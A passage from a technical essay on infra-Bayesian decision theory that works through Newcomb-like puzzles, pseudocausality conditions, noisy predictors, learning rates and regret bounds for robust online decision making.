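Conditioning can also yield the rule that a contradiction counts as the best outcome. To evaluate an action, the agent can condition on taking it, as an evidential agent does. An agent that assumes the worst then has to decide what to do with the probability of the outcomes that conditioning rules out.

Diffractor illustrates this with two distributions that gave an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The event then happens. Suppose that, given the event, each distribution leads to an average reward of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each distribution, the agent keeps the event's original probability and assigns some fixed value to the remaining probability.

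| Value assigned to what didn't happen | Distribution that gave the event 0.2 | Distribution that gave the event 0.8 | Murphy picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | the first |
| 1 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 | the second |

If the value is 0, the agent plans around the distribution that gave the event a low probability, when it should plan around the one that gave it a high probability. Setting the value to 1 corrects this, and Diffractor proved that doing so is the same as sending everything that conflicts with the event to ⊥.

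This suits the agent's own choices, because after deciding on one action it no longer cares how the others would have turned out. For events outside its control, such as a coin toss, Diffractor instead uses the payoff the agent expects in the cases it didn't see. So an agent asked for $100 after the coin lands tails still counts the $10,000 it would have received on heads, and sticks to its plan to pay.

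The calculation also deals with the cosmic-ray problem described earlier, in which an agent avoids its best action because it expects to take that action only if radiation has damaged it. In Diffractor's version, going left is worth 0.4, going right is worth 0.5, and either is worth 0 if cosmic rays caused it. Suppose the agent's only distribution gives 99.9% to going left undamaged and 0.1% to going right because of cosmic rays. Then

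- left: 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006
- right: 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999

The agent goes right for a bad reason. Nearly all of the 0.999 is credit for doing something it was sure it wouldn't do, so it would go right just as readily if a cliff were there.

Diffractor solves this by giving the agent a second distribution, with 99.9% on going right undamaged and 0.1% on going left because of cosmic rays. Murphy picks the first distribution for going left, so its value is still 0.4006. He now picks the second for going right, so its value is 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005, and the agent goes right. In general, for each policy the agent might follow, the set should contain a distribution under which the agent probably follows it. Hard-coding every possible forecast satisfies this condition automatically.

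### Whether the method only returns what its user puts in

One critic of infra-Bayesianism considers Nirvana a trick that amounts to deleting the cases in which Omega is wrong. The user assigns those cases infinite value, knowing that a worst-case agent will ignore them. One-boxing then follows from the stipulation that Omega is right, so the critic doesn't count it as a discovery. The critic sees the failure in the transparent puzzle as confirmation, because the method includes no analysis of the problem that would still work when the trick doesn't apply.

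The critic's account seems right for the opaque puzzle, since an evidential agent that gave Omega's errors probability zero would compare the same two payoffs. But the transparent puzzle is harder to fit into that account. Someone who crossed out every false forecast by hand would keep only the four correct ones and choose 1/1 or 1/2. The infra-Bayesian agent, which assumes only that nobody will catch Omega in a mistake, doesn't reach that answer. So the method doesn't recover the full stipulation that Omega is perfect.

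The theory can use the full stipulation through a hypothesis that maps each policy directly to its possible histories, with no hard-coded forecasts. *Belief functions and decision theory* includes a theorem that an agent with such a hypothesis chooses as an updateless agent would, so it gets the transparent puzzle right. But the critic's complaint is strongest here, because the hypothesis simply specifies what each policy earns. Diffractor admits that solving puzzles this way is "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis, and says that the more interesting question is whether an agent could learn it.

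Kosoy's reply to the critic is also about learning. She notes that Nirvana is unnecessary because ⊥ serves the same purpose, but her main point is that causal and evidential decision theory both assume an agent that already knows how its world works. She prefers to ask how a learning agent does when it plays such a game repeatedly. An infra-Bayesian learner reaches the best reward where classical reinforcement learners fall short, as long as the game meets a condition that rules out the full-box form with a perfect Omega.

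On this view, the set of hard-coded environments is useful because a learner can hold it as one hypothesis among many. Other hypotheses might be that the box is always empty or that someone fills it at random. A family of hypotheses is learnable if some way of choosing policies brings the agent's regret towards zero on every hypothesis in the family as the agent becomes more patient. Diffractor proved that if a family is learnable, an agent that starts with a prior over it and chooses the best policy for that prior will learn it. In the original Newcomb's problem, such an agent learns to take one box if Omega is predicting it, without being told in advance that Omega exists.

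Kosoy also expects this kind of learning to be much faster than trying policies one at a time, because the hypotheses share the structure of the puzzles they describe. The number of rounds needed should then depend on how complicated the situation is. So far this is partly a hope. She describes infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as a standard for algorithms to meet. When she replied to the critic, algorithms with good guarantees existed for some simpler problems but not for the general class that includes counterfactual mugging.

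## A test for which predictors can be refuted

The condition an infra-Bayesian learner needs is called pseudocausality. A puzzle is pseudocausal if the agent can follow a best policy and know that any misprediction that leaves it worse off also gives it a nonzero chance, however small, of proving the predictor wrong.

Gelb's definition doesn't mention mispredictions. It compares policies under accurate forecasts, and it uses two notions:

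- The possible histories of a policy π are those with positive probability when the agent follows π and the predictor forecasts π.
- A history is compatible with a policy if every action in it is the one the policy would take at that point. The observations can be anything, including things that an accurate predictor would never let the agent see.

A puzzle is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

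if all possible histories of π are compatible with π*, then π is optimal too.

Suppose the predictor wrongly forecasts π when the agent follows π*. The agent then sees what a π agent would see. If all possible histories of π are compatible with π*, it also does what a π agent would do at every step, so it gets a π agent's payoff and never contradicts the forecast. In that case, the condition requires π to be optimal, so that the misprediction does not lower the agent's payoff.

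### Two puzzles put to the test

In the full-box form, the optimal policies are 1/1 and 1/2, and the puzzle passes if either one meets the condition. Policy 1/2 fails because of 2/2. The histories compatible with 1/2 are "full, takes one" and "empty, takes both", and the second is the only possible history under 2/2. The condition would therefore require 2/2 to be optimal, but 2/2 earns $1,000 and 1/2 earns $1,000,000. Policy 1/1 fails because of 2/1, whose only possible history is "empty, takes one". That history is also compatible with 1/1, but 2/1 earns nothing. So the full-box form is not pseudocausal, and the two pairs of policies that show this are the two harmful errors in the table of sixteen that were not refuted.

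The empty-box form has one optimal policy, 2/1. The histories compatible with it are "full, takes both" and "empty, takes one". Policy 1/1 produces "full, takes one", and policies 1/2 and 2/2 both produce "empty, takes both". No worse policy produces a history compatible with 2/1, so the puzzle is pseudocausal.

A puzzle can pass the test even if the two policies usually look alike. In counterfactual mugging, suppose an agent refuses to pay. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing, which is compatible with being a payer because a payer has no decision to make on heads. If it lands tails, the agent refuses, which a payer would not do. That one incompatible history is enough for the puzzle to pass, however rarely the coin lands tails.

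Only an environment that depends on the policy can fail this test. An ordinary environment always passes, because two policies that act the same way in every situation one of them encounters get the same reward there.

### The earlier condition on belief functions

Diffractor's original condition, from 2020, applies to the agent's hypothesis instead of the puzzle. The hypothesis is a belief function, which assigns to each policy the set of probability distributions over histories that the agent considers possible if it follows that policy. If a distribution is in the set for π, and all the histories it makes possible are compatible with π′, the condition requires that it also be in the set for π′. Roughly, what happens to the agent can't depend on what it would do in situations that have no chance of arising.

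The full-box form fails this test too. With a perfect predictor, the set for each policy contains one distribution. For 2/2, that distribution gives "empty, takes both" with certainty. This history is also compatible with 1/2, but the only distribution in the set for 1/2 gives "full, takes one" with certainty. Adding the missing distribution makes the belief function meet the condition, but an agent that assumes the worst then expects $1,000 from 1/2, the bad result from the previous section.

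Diffractor's 2020 condition ignores payoffs and compares every policy with every other, whereas Gelb's concerns only whether a worse policy can pass for an optimal one. In the empty-box form, the set for 1/1 contains "full, takes one", which is compatible with 1/2, but the set for 1/2 contains only "empty, takes both". The puzzle therefore fails Diffractor's condition as it stands, although it passes Gelb's. The missing distributions are the lucky errors, in which Omega's mistake gives the agent a million it wouldn't otherwise have had. Adding them changes no policy's worst case, and 1/2 still guarantees $1,000. An agent that disliked seeing a full box might not consider these errors lucky. Diffractor's condition covers such agents, but Gelb's doesn't need to because her puzzles specify the payoffs.

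Diffractor later proved a result that explains why the encoding in the previous section couldn't capture the full-box form. Suppose a hypothesis describes a process that starts in some state, perhaps an unknown one, and then responds to the agent's actions one at a time, with contradictions allowed. Subject to some technical requirements, any such hypothesis is pseudocausal in Diffractor's sense, however its states are chosen. To describe a problem that isn't pseudocausal, a hypothesis has to let the agent's policy affect the starting state, as if the world already contained a record of the policy for Omega to consult.

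### How the standard puzzles fare

Every row in this table except one has a perfect predictor. The third column lists any worse policy that an observer could never tell apart from the best one.

| Puzzle | Best policy | Worse policy that can pass for it | Gelb's condition | 2020 condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Newcomb's problem | take one box | none | holds | holds |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay on tails | none | holds | holds |
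| XOR blackmail | refuse | none | holds | holds |
| Death in Damascus, with an unpredictable coin for sale at a low price | buy the coin and follow it | none | holds | holds |
| Transparent boxes, empty-box form | 2/1 | none | holds | fails until one adds the lucky errors |
| Transparent boxes, full-box form, where Omega sometimes fills the box by mistake | 1/1 or 1/2 | none | holds | holds |
| Transparent boxes, full-box form | 1/1 or 1/2 | 2/1 for the first, 2/2 for the second | fails | fails |
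| Parfit's hitchhiker | pay in town | refuse in town | fails | fails |

The hitchhiker problem fails the test because a man who would refuse to pay has only one possible history, in which he stays in the desert, and that history is compatible with being willing to pay. Diffractor calls problems like the last two acausal, though strictly the term covers all policy-dependent problems, including pseudocausal ones.

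Experiments have not yet tested the difficult rows. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents the first implemented infra-Bayesian agent, which found the best policy in the original Newcomb's problem, two versions of Death in Damascus, and a coordination game. In all of these problems, the agent always gets to choose, even if the forecast is false.

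### What the condition guarantees

Gelb's theorem connects the original puzzle, in which the predictor is accurate by definition, with the encoded version, in which Murphy picks the forecast and a contradiction deletes probability. The agent plays round after round, with losses between 0 and 1 in each. A discount factor γ, just below 1 for a patient agent, sets how much each round counts relative to the one before:

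total loss = (1 − γ) × (L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …)

Let L* be the lowest expected loss per round in the original puzzle. If the puzzle is pseudocausal, then as γ approaches 1:

- the lowest loss an agent can guarantee in the encoded puzzle approaches L*;
- any policies whose loss in the encoded puzzle approaches the optimum also approach the optimum in the original.

The second part matters more to a learner, because an agent that includes the encoded puzzle among its hypotheses and learns to do well under that hypothesis will also do well against a real predictor.

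The proof goes as follows.

1. The encoded puzzle is never easier than the original. Murphy can always forecast correctly, in which case the agent's loss is the same in both. No policy can therefore guarantee a loss below L*. This step works for any puzzle.
2. Now let the agent follow π* in every round, and suppose Murphy makes a forecast that costs it more than L*. This is where the proof uses pseudocausality. If the agent had no chance of contradicting the forecast, all possible histories of the forecast policy would be compatible with π*. That policy would then be optimal, and the agent would lose only L*. So every costly forecast carries some risk of contradiction. There are finitely many forecasts, so there is a number α, less than 1, such that each costly forecast leaves at most a fraction α of the probability in place.
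3. A contradiction deletes the whole history, including the losses the agent suffered in earlier rounds. If Murphy makes m costly forecasts, at most αᵐ of the probability survives, so the total loss is at most αᵐ. The total is also at most 1 − γᵐ + γᵐL*, which is what the agent would lose if the first m rounds each cost 1 and the rest cost L*. When m is large, the first bound is close to zero. When m is small, a patient agent hardly notices m bad rounds, and the second bound is close to L*. Whatever m Murphy chooses, he can't push the loss far above L*, and as γ approaches 1 the excess vanishes.
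4. By the first step, a policy's loss in the original puzzle lies between L* and its loss in the encoded one. If the encoded loss approaches L*, the original loss must do so too.

How patient the agent has to be depends on α. Take counterfactual mugging with a coin that lands tails only once in a thousand tosses. Count winning $10,000 as a loss of 0, getting nothing as 0.990 and paying $100 as 1. With accurate forecasts, an agent that would pay loses 0.001 a round on average. Murphy would rather forecast a refusal, since the agent then gets nothing on heads and can contradict him only on tails, so α is 0.999. If all rounds count equally, the worst Murphy can do is roughly this:

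| Number of rounds | Average loss of an agent that always pays | Average loss of an agent that always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.364 | 0.990 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.990 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.990 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.990 |

In a single round, paying is barely better than refusing. Over 10,000 rounds, Murphy does best by making the false forecast about 990 times and forecasting correctly in the rest, because further false forecasts would remove more loss than they add. Over a million rounds, he gains almost nothing from false forecasts.

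Gelb presents pseudocausality as a sufficient condition, but it is also necessary. Suppose a puzzle fails the test. If the agent follows a suboptimal policy in some round, Murphy forecasts it correctly and the agent loses more than L*. If the agent follows an optimal policy, Murphy forecasts a worse one that the agent's actions don't contradict, and the agent again loses more than L*. Because there are finitely many policies, the loss exceeds L* by at least some fixed amount in every round, and being more patient doesn't reduce this excess. In the full-box form, L* is 0, but the agent loses at least 0.999 in every round.

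### A graded version for decisions made once

The theorem lets many small chances of contradiction add up. They can't add up for an agent that decides only once, so the size of the chance matters. Diffractor handles this with a graded condition called x-pseudocausality, where x is greater than 0 and at most 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a contradiction is worth 1.

Suppose the predictor forecasts π while the agent follows π′. Let μ be any distribution in the set for π. The condition is

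μ(the history contradicts π′) ≥ x · inf d_TV(μ, ν), over ν in the set for π′

The left side is the agent's chance of proving the forecast wrong. The d_TV on the right measures how far the false forecast has moved the probabilities from what an accurate one would have produced. The "inf" selects the closest distribution in the set for π′ if there are several. A false forecast that changes the probabilities a great deal must therefore leave the agent a good chance of refuting it, and x determines how large that chance must be for a given change.

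d_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no outcome is possible under both. It is also the share of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

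This second description explains why the condition works. Let d be the distance between μ and ν. Each distribution splits into a part they share and a remainder of size d. With an accurate forecast, the agent gets the shared part and the remainder of ν, which is worth at most x × d if no outcome is worth more than x. With the false forecast, the agent still gets the shared part, and the condition ensures that its chance of a contradiction is at least x × d. Since a contradiction is worth 1, this adds at least x × d, which covers the most the agent could have lost. Diffractor concludes that if a hypothesis is x-pseudocausal and all ordinary rewards lie between 0 and x, letting the predictor make mistakes doesn't change the worst-case value of any policy.

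The largest x that works varies widely among the puzzles that pass Gelb's test. In the original Newcomb's problem, x is 1 because the agent is certain to refute a false forecast. In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, it is ½ because the forecast changes what happens on both heads and tails, but the agent can refute it only on tails. In XOR blackmail with a 1% risk of termites, it is 0.01 because a predictor who mistakes a payer for a refuser sends a letter only when there are termites. This error saves the payer money, as an earlier section explained. It still counts because the graded condition, like the 2020 condition, has to hold for any payoffs on the scale.

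In the full-box form, a forecast of 2/2 for a 1/2 agent gives a distance of 1 and no chance of contradiction, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ x, which no positive x satisfies.

### Judgement by Anubis

Diffractor illustrates the graded condition with a devout Buddhist who dies in Egypt and comes before Anubis, the god who judges the dead. Anubis sends those he favours to the afterlife, and the monster Ammit devours the others. Anubis bases his decision entirely on what the agent would do in one improbable situation.

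Suppose that 1% of the dead meet the situation whatever Anubis has forecast, and that he favours those who would behave well in it. The afterlife is worth 1 and being devoured is worth 0. An agent that would behave well is certain to reach the afterlife if Anubis judges it correctly. If he wrongly expects it to behave badly, Ammit devours it 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it meets the situation, behaves well and contradicts the forecast, which is worth 1. The mistaken forecast therefore reduces the agent's expected value from 1 to 0.01. Gelb's theorem does not help here, because the agent dies only once.

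The problem is that the forecast determines almost everything, but the agent can test it only one time in a hundred. Anubis's forecast could matter less. Suppose Ammit devours only 1% of the agents who don't meet the situation and whom Anubis expects to behave badly, and the rest go on to the afterlife. Alternatively, the forecast could keep its full effect while the agent scales down its rewards, so that the afterlife is worth 0.01 and a contradiction is still worth 1.

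| Version | Chance of contradiction | Distance | Largest x | Value if Anubis is right | Value if Anubis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast decides everything, afterlife worth 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Forecast has a weak effect, afterlife worth 1 | 0.01 | 0.0199 | about 0.5 | 1 | 0.9901 |
| Forecast decides everything, afterlife worth 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Weakening the forecast removes nearly all of the harm. The rest disappears if the afterlife is worth ½, which is within the new limit for x, because the agent then gets 0.5 from an accurate forecast and 0.50005 from a false one. Shrinking the scale removes the harm completely, since a 1% chance of a contradiction is now worth as much as certain entry to the afterlife.

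The agent has no control over Anubis's power, but its designer can set the scale. Diffractor notes that a smaller scale lets the method handle more puzzles but strengthens the agent's urge to defy predictions of its own behaviour. The urge comes from the credit described in the previous section, which an agent gives an action for the probability that it would have done something else. If every distribution in its hypothesis gives it at least a 2% chance of staying back from a cliff, stepping off earns a credit of at least 0.02, twice the value of the afterlife.

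## Giving the predictor a small chance of error

A perfect Omega never shows a full large box to an agent it expects to take both boxes, so the agent can never prove that prediction wrong. The simplest fix is that when Omega expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing the large one full, it still fills the large box with a small probability ε. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* includes this noisy version of the full-box form.

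If the forecasts are accurate, policies 1/1 and 1/2 still earn $1,000,000 in every round. Policy 2/2 earns $1,000 plus ε × $1,000,000 on average, because each error by the predictor raises the payoff from $1,000 to $1,001,000. Leaving the $1,000 therefore remains better as long as ε is below 0.999. In most of the examples below, ε is 1%, so policy 2/2 earns $11,000 on average.

### What conditioning recommends

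Take the evidential agent from earlier, which gives each of the four policies probability ¼. With a perfect Omega, "the box is full and the agent takes both" had probability zero. With ε at 1%, the possibilities are these:

| What the agent sees | Takes only the large box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| large box full | probability 0.5, value $1,000,000 | probability 0.005, value $1,001,000 |
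| large box empty | probability 0.2475, value $0 | probability 0.2475, value $1,000 |

With the noise added, every value is defined. When the agent sees the million, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, however small ε is, so it takes both. It also takes both when the large box is empty, so its policy is 2/2. It averages $11,000 with this policy, which costs it $989,000 a round.

Noise in the predictor doesn't always remove the 0/0. An agent that is certain it follows policy 1/2 assigns probability zero to taking both boxes when the large one is full, however often Omega errs. The agent has to be unsure of its own behaviour as well, or actually act at random occasionally.

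Bayesian learning improves in one respect. Earlier, a 2/2 agent that was 99.9% sure of a perfect Omega had to abandon that belief as soon as it saw a full box. If Omega slips 1% of the time, the comparison becomes

- noisy Omega: 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999
- random filling, once in a million rounds: 0.001 × 0.000001 = 0.000000001

and the agent stays almost certain of Omega. But it still can't learn that its policy matters, because a 2/2 agent would see the same pattern of full and empty boxes if someone filled the box in a random 1% of rounds, whatever the agent's policy. The full boxes are informative only to someone who knows what Omega forecast and sees an agent leave the thousand behind.

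### Why one round gives a tie

The infra-Bayesian agent considers every forecast Omega might have made. If Omega never errs, a history that contradicts the forecast has zero probability. Giving Omega a small chance of error helps by keeping that probability above zero.

The best possible payout is now $1,001,000, so that amount counts as a loss of 0. Other payouts count as the shortfall from $1,001,000, divided by $1,001,000:

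- $1,000,000 is a loss of α = 1 − 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 0.001.
- $1,000 is a loss of β = 1 − 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.999.
- Nothing at all is a loss of 1.

For both the 1/2 and 2/2 policies, the worst forecast Murphy can choose in a single round is 2/2. The policies do as follows under that forecast.

| Large box | Probability | Agent with policy 2/2 | Agent with policy 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
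| empty | 1 − ε | takes both, as forecast: loss β | takes both, as forecast: loss β |
| full | ε | takes both, as forecast: loss 0 | takes one, contradicting the forecast: loss 0 |

Each policy has the same expected loss, β(1 − ε), because the theory counts a contradiction as the best possible result, and the 2/2 agent gets the best possible result anyway when Omega predicts wrongly.

The tie ends in the second round. When Omega slips for a 2/2 agent, the agent pockets $1,001,000 and play goes on, with another probable loss to come. When it slips for a 1/2 agent, the contradiction deletes the whole history, including the losses in every other round. Over two rounds with the forecast 2/2 each time, the average loss per round is:

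| Large box in the two rounds | Probability | Agent with policy 2/2 | Agent with policy 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty, empty | (1 − ε)² | β | β |
| empty, full | ε(1 − ε) | β/2 | deleted |
| full, empty | ε(1 − ε) | β/2 | deleted |
| full, full | ε² | 0 | deleted |
| Expected average loss | | β(1 − ε) | β(1 − ε)² |

The same reasoning applies to any number of rounds n. An agent that always follows 2/2 has a worst-case average loss of β(1 − ε), however long it plays. For an agent that always follows 1/2 and that Omega mispredicts every time, the loss is β(1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 1%, the factor (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.37 after 100 rounds and 0.00004 after 1,000.

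For errors to expose a wrong forecast, Omega has to sometimes fill the box for agents it expects to take both. Suppose its only error is sometimes leaving the box empty for agents it expects to take one. If it forecasts 2/2 for a 1/2 agent, the box is always empty, the agent takes both, and nothing contradicts the forecast. Similarly, an honest hitchhiker has some chance of proving Parfit's driver wrong if she occasionally stops for someone she expects not to pay, but not if her only error is occasionally driving past someone she trusts.

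### How fast the agent learns

As in counterfactual mugging, Murphy does best over many rounds by mispredicting only some of the time. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* shows that 1/2 becomes the best policy after enough rounds and that its loss converges to α. It doesn't give a rate of convergence, but a short calculation does.

Suppose the agent follows 1/2 throughout, and Murphy forecasts 2/2 in k of the n rounds and forecasts correctly in the others. The probability that no contradiction occurs is (1 − ε)ᵏ. If none does, the agent has lost β in k rounds and α in the other n − k, so its expected average loss is

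L(k) = (1 − ε)ᵏ × (α + (k/n)(β − α))

Each additional false forecast adds one bad round but removes a fraction ε of the total. To see where Murphy should stop, ignore α for a moment, since it is only 0.001. He then wants to make k(1 − ε)ᵏ as large as possible. Going from k to k + 1 multiplies this by (1 − ε)(k + 1)/k, which is above 1 only while k is below (1 − ε)/ε. So he stops near k = 1/ε. At that point (1 − ε)ᵏ is close to 1/e, where e is 2.718…, and the agent's loss is about

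1/ε × 1/n × 1/e = 1/(e × ε × n)

With α included, this is an upper limit on the excess, the amount by which the loss exceeds α. For ε = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the formula gives 1/271.8, or 0.0037. Trying each value of k in the exact expression gives a largest loss of 0.0040, at k = 89. Of this, 0.0010 is α, so the excess is 0.0030. Murphy stops at 89 rather than 100 because each contradiction also removes the small loss of α in all the other rounds.

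Converted back into dollars, the worst-case averages for ε = 0.01 are:

| Rounds | Murphy's best number of false forecasts against 1/2 | Always 1/2 | Always 2/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 10 | 10 | $96,600 | $11,000 |
| 100 | 99 | $635,000 | $11,000 |
| 1,000 | 98 | $964,000 | $11,000 |
| 10,000 | 89 | $997,000 | $11,000 |
| 100,000 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $11,000 |

The excess in the last row is exactly zero. From 98,901 rounds onwards, even one false forecast removes more loss than it adds. This result depends on the $1,000,000 counting as a small loss. If it counted as no loss, Murphy would always want to mispredict about 100 times.

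The speed of learning depends roughly on the product of ε and n. By the formula, the excess falls below 0.01 after about 37/ε rounds, which is 3,700 rounds if Omega errs one time in a hundred and 37 million if it errs one time in a million.

These dollar figures are calculated as if a contradicted history had paid the top prize in every round, so they don't show what the agent would earn from an Omega that really is mistaken. If Omega kept predicting 2/2 for a 1/2 agent, the agent would average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, which is slightly less than a 2/2 agent gets. The guarantee is useful because an agent that learns to do well by this measure will follow 1/2, and an accurate Omega will then pay it the million.

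The noise also lets bad results provide evidence against the hypothesis that Omega is there. If a 1/2 agent sees a thousand empty boxes in a row, that record has a probability of at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, under this hypothesis. Its probability is 1 under a rival hypothesis on which the box is always empty. With a perfect Omega, both hypotheses allow the record a probability of 1, because Murphy can explain every empty box with a false forecast that the agent will never refute.

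### Whether perfection should make a difference

If ε is zero, the factor (1 − ε)ᵏ is always 1 and Murphy loses nothing by making false forecasts. He therefore makes one in every round, and the agent's average loss is β however many rounds it plays. So an agent that plays forever learns to leave the thousand behind if Omega errs once in a trillion rounds, but not if Omega never errs. It seems odd that such a small difference in Omega's error rate should change what the agent learns.

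Arif Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, argues that it shouldn't matter in Newcomb's problem whether the predictor is infallible, meaning certain to be correct in fact. He accepts that the opposite view is intuitively attractive, but considers it irrational and attributes it to a well-documented cognitive illusion. Nozick held such a view, favouring one box if the predictor was perfect and both if it was only nearly perfect.

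The arithmetic of the opaque-box problem supports Ahmed. If the predictor's accuracy rises from 99.9999% to 100%, the average payoff for one-boxing rises from $999,999 to $1,000,000, and the average payoff for two-boxing falls from $1,001 to $1,000. These one-dollar changes give an evidential agent no reason to change its choice. A causal agent has no reason to change either, because it takes both boxes at any level of accuracy. Someone who switches at exactly 100% therefore needs another reason.

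The certainty effect, people's tendency to give a sure thing more weight than its probability warrants, is a likely candidate for the illusion. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between a certain $30 and an 80% chance of $45, and 78% took the certain $30. When the chances were a quarter as large, 25% for $30 and 20% for $45, most people preferred the $45. Dividing both chances by four shouldn't change which gamble is better. Ahmed's references, as listed on PhilArchive, include Maurice Allais's 1953 article describing choices of this kind.

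The jump in the transparent puzzle might look like a counterexample to Ahmed, since perfection seems to make a real difference there. But the jump exists only for an agent that plays forever. For any fixed number of rounds, the worst-case average changes smoothly with ε. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent with policy 1/2 can count on:

| Chance that Omega slips | Worst-case average |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $997,000 |
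| 1 in 10,000 | $633,000 |
| 1 in a million | $10,950 |
| 1 in 100 million | $1,100 |
| never | $1,000 |

An agent with a limited lifetime may thus find a nearly perfect Omega just as hard to learn about as a perfect one. Its choice of policy also need not change when ε reaches zero. Suppose the agent plays two rounds and assigns 99.9% probability to the noisy Omega and 0.1% to someone who fills the box at random half the time. If the box is filled at random, leaving the thousand behind costs an average of $500 a round, or $0.50 when weighted by the prior. With the noisy Omega, always following 1/2 instead of 2/2 raises the worst-case average by about ε × $1,000,000. The agent therefore prefers 1/2 if ε is above about 1 in 2 million, and 2/2 if ε is below that, including at zero.

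Ahmed is also asking a different question, namely what someone should choose when they already know how the predictor works. In the transparent puzzle, an updateless agent with that knowledge chooses a policy beginning with 1 for the same reason at ε = 0 and at ε = 0.01. The jump concerns what an agent that started out unsure of the forecast could learn from unlimited experience. One can agree with Ahmed about the choice and still conclude that a perfect predictor leaves no evidence to learn from.

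His criticism applies more directly to Yudkowsky and Soares's proviso about acts of probability zero. Under that proviso, an evidential agent that sees the million takes only the large box if Omega is perfect, but takes both boxes if Omega errs once in a trillion rounds. Its average payoff falls from $1,000,000 to about $1,000 because of a difference it would almost certainly never observe.

There may still be a good reason to treat some perfect predictors differently. Kment (2023), in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, proposes judging an option by how likely a good outcome is in possible worlds where the agent takes it and everything the decision can't causally affect stays as it actually is. On this account, whether one should follow evidential or causal theory can depend on whether one believes these unaffected facts determine one's act. If Omega is perfect because it has read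 a brain state that settles the choice, there may be no possible world where the agent has that brain state and chooses otherwise. The reason for Omega's accuracy would then matter, and a predictor that had merely been lucky every time would not need different treatment.

### Algorithms with proven guarantees

The rate of 1/(e × ε × n) applies to an agent that already follows policy 1/2. A learner also needs an algorithm for finding out which of its hypotheses is true without losing too much along the way. A regret bound is a proven limit on that loss. For example, if total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero at least as fast as 1/√T.

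Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved bounds of this kind for a bandit problem in which each slot machine, or "arm", has a set of possible distributions instead of a single one. The set for each arm is fixed but unknown, and in each round an adversary picks a distribution from it. Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, builds on a standard method called UCB, which estimates each arm's value optimistically and plays the arm with the highest estimate. The agent then either has chosen well or learns from the result that its estimate was wrong, which can't happen too often. The upper bounds cover hypothesis classes with a linear structure, which lets the agent apply what it learns from one arm to others.

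Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, treat a much wider class of problems. The agent chooses an action and receives an observation, from which it calculates a reward. A model assigns to each action a set of probability distributions over observations, and nature may choose from that set in any way, including in response to everything the agent has done before. The regret of an algorithm against a model is

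T × (best guaranteed reward per round) − (expected total reward)

for the environment, among those the model allows, that makes the difference largest. Their algorithm keeps an estimate of how the world responds and draws its actions from a distribution chosen so that the agent either does well or learns something that separates the remaining models. The estimator works by imitating a prediction market.

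One application is to repeated episodes in a world with a limited number of states. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the total regret over T episodes is at most of the order of

H × √(S³ × A × T)

apart from logarithmic factors. The previous bound grew as T to the power ⅔. Cutting the average regret to a tenth would therefore take about 100 times as many episodes under the new bound, compared with 1,000 times as many under the old one. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, though, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve regret proportional to √T in this setting.

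These bounds do not yet cover the noisy transparent puzzle as infra-Bayesianism encodes it. Appel and Kosoy's models use sets of ordinary distributions, whose probabilities add up to 1, but a contradiction removes some of the probability. This is not a problem in the original Newcomb's problem, because the agent refutes every false forecast with certainty, so one can delete those forecasts beforehand and keep an ordinary distribution for each policy. In the noisy puzzle, an agent with policy 1/2 refutes the forecast 2/2 only 1% of the time, so 99% of the probability remains. Deleting that forecast would mean assuming that Omega is right. Scaling the 99% back up to 1 would be worse, because policy 1/2 would then guarantee only $1,000 and policy 2/2 would guarantee $11,000, so the agent would learn to take both boxes. Counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail raise the same problem, because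 an agent in them also refutes some false forecasts only part of the time.

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* follows this division. It covers known regret bounds in its part on ordinary sets of distributions and the Newcomb-like puzzles in the next part.

Treating a whole policy as a single action is one way to bring the puzzle within the existing bounds. Appel and Kosoy do this for repeated episodes. The agent picks a policy at the start of an episode, and the observation is everything that happens in it. Their definition allows a model to assign a full box to policy 1/2 and an empty one to policy 2/2, so it allows even a perfect Omega. An agent with that model among its hypotheses could try 1/2, find the million and keep choosing that policy.

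As with Exp3, this works only if Omega forecasts the policy the agent has picked for the current round. The agent still has to choose among every possible policy, though it can now use its models to learn something about those it hasn't tried. The approach also builds Omega's accuracy into the hypothesis, so the agent never has to consider a false forecast.

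## Having the agent sometimes act at random

The noise can also come from the agent. Suppose Omega never slips, but the agent occasionally does the opposite of what it meant to do. An Omega that can foresee those occasions will sometimes fill the large box for an agent it believes to be a two-boxer, which gives the agent a chance to prove Omega wrong.

### Why trying new actions is not enough

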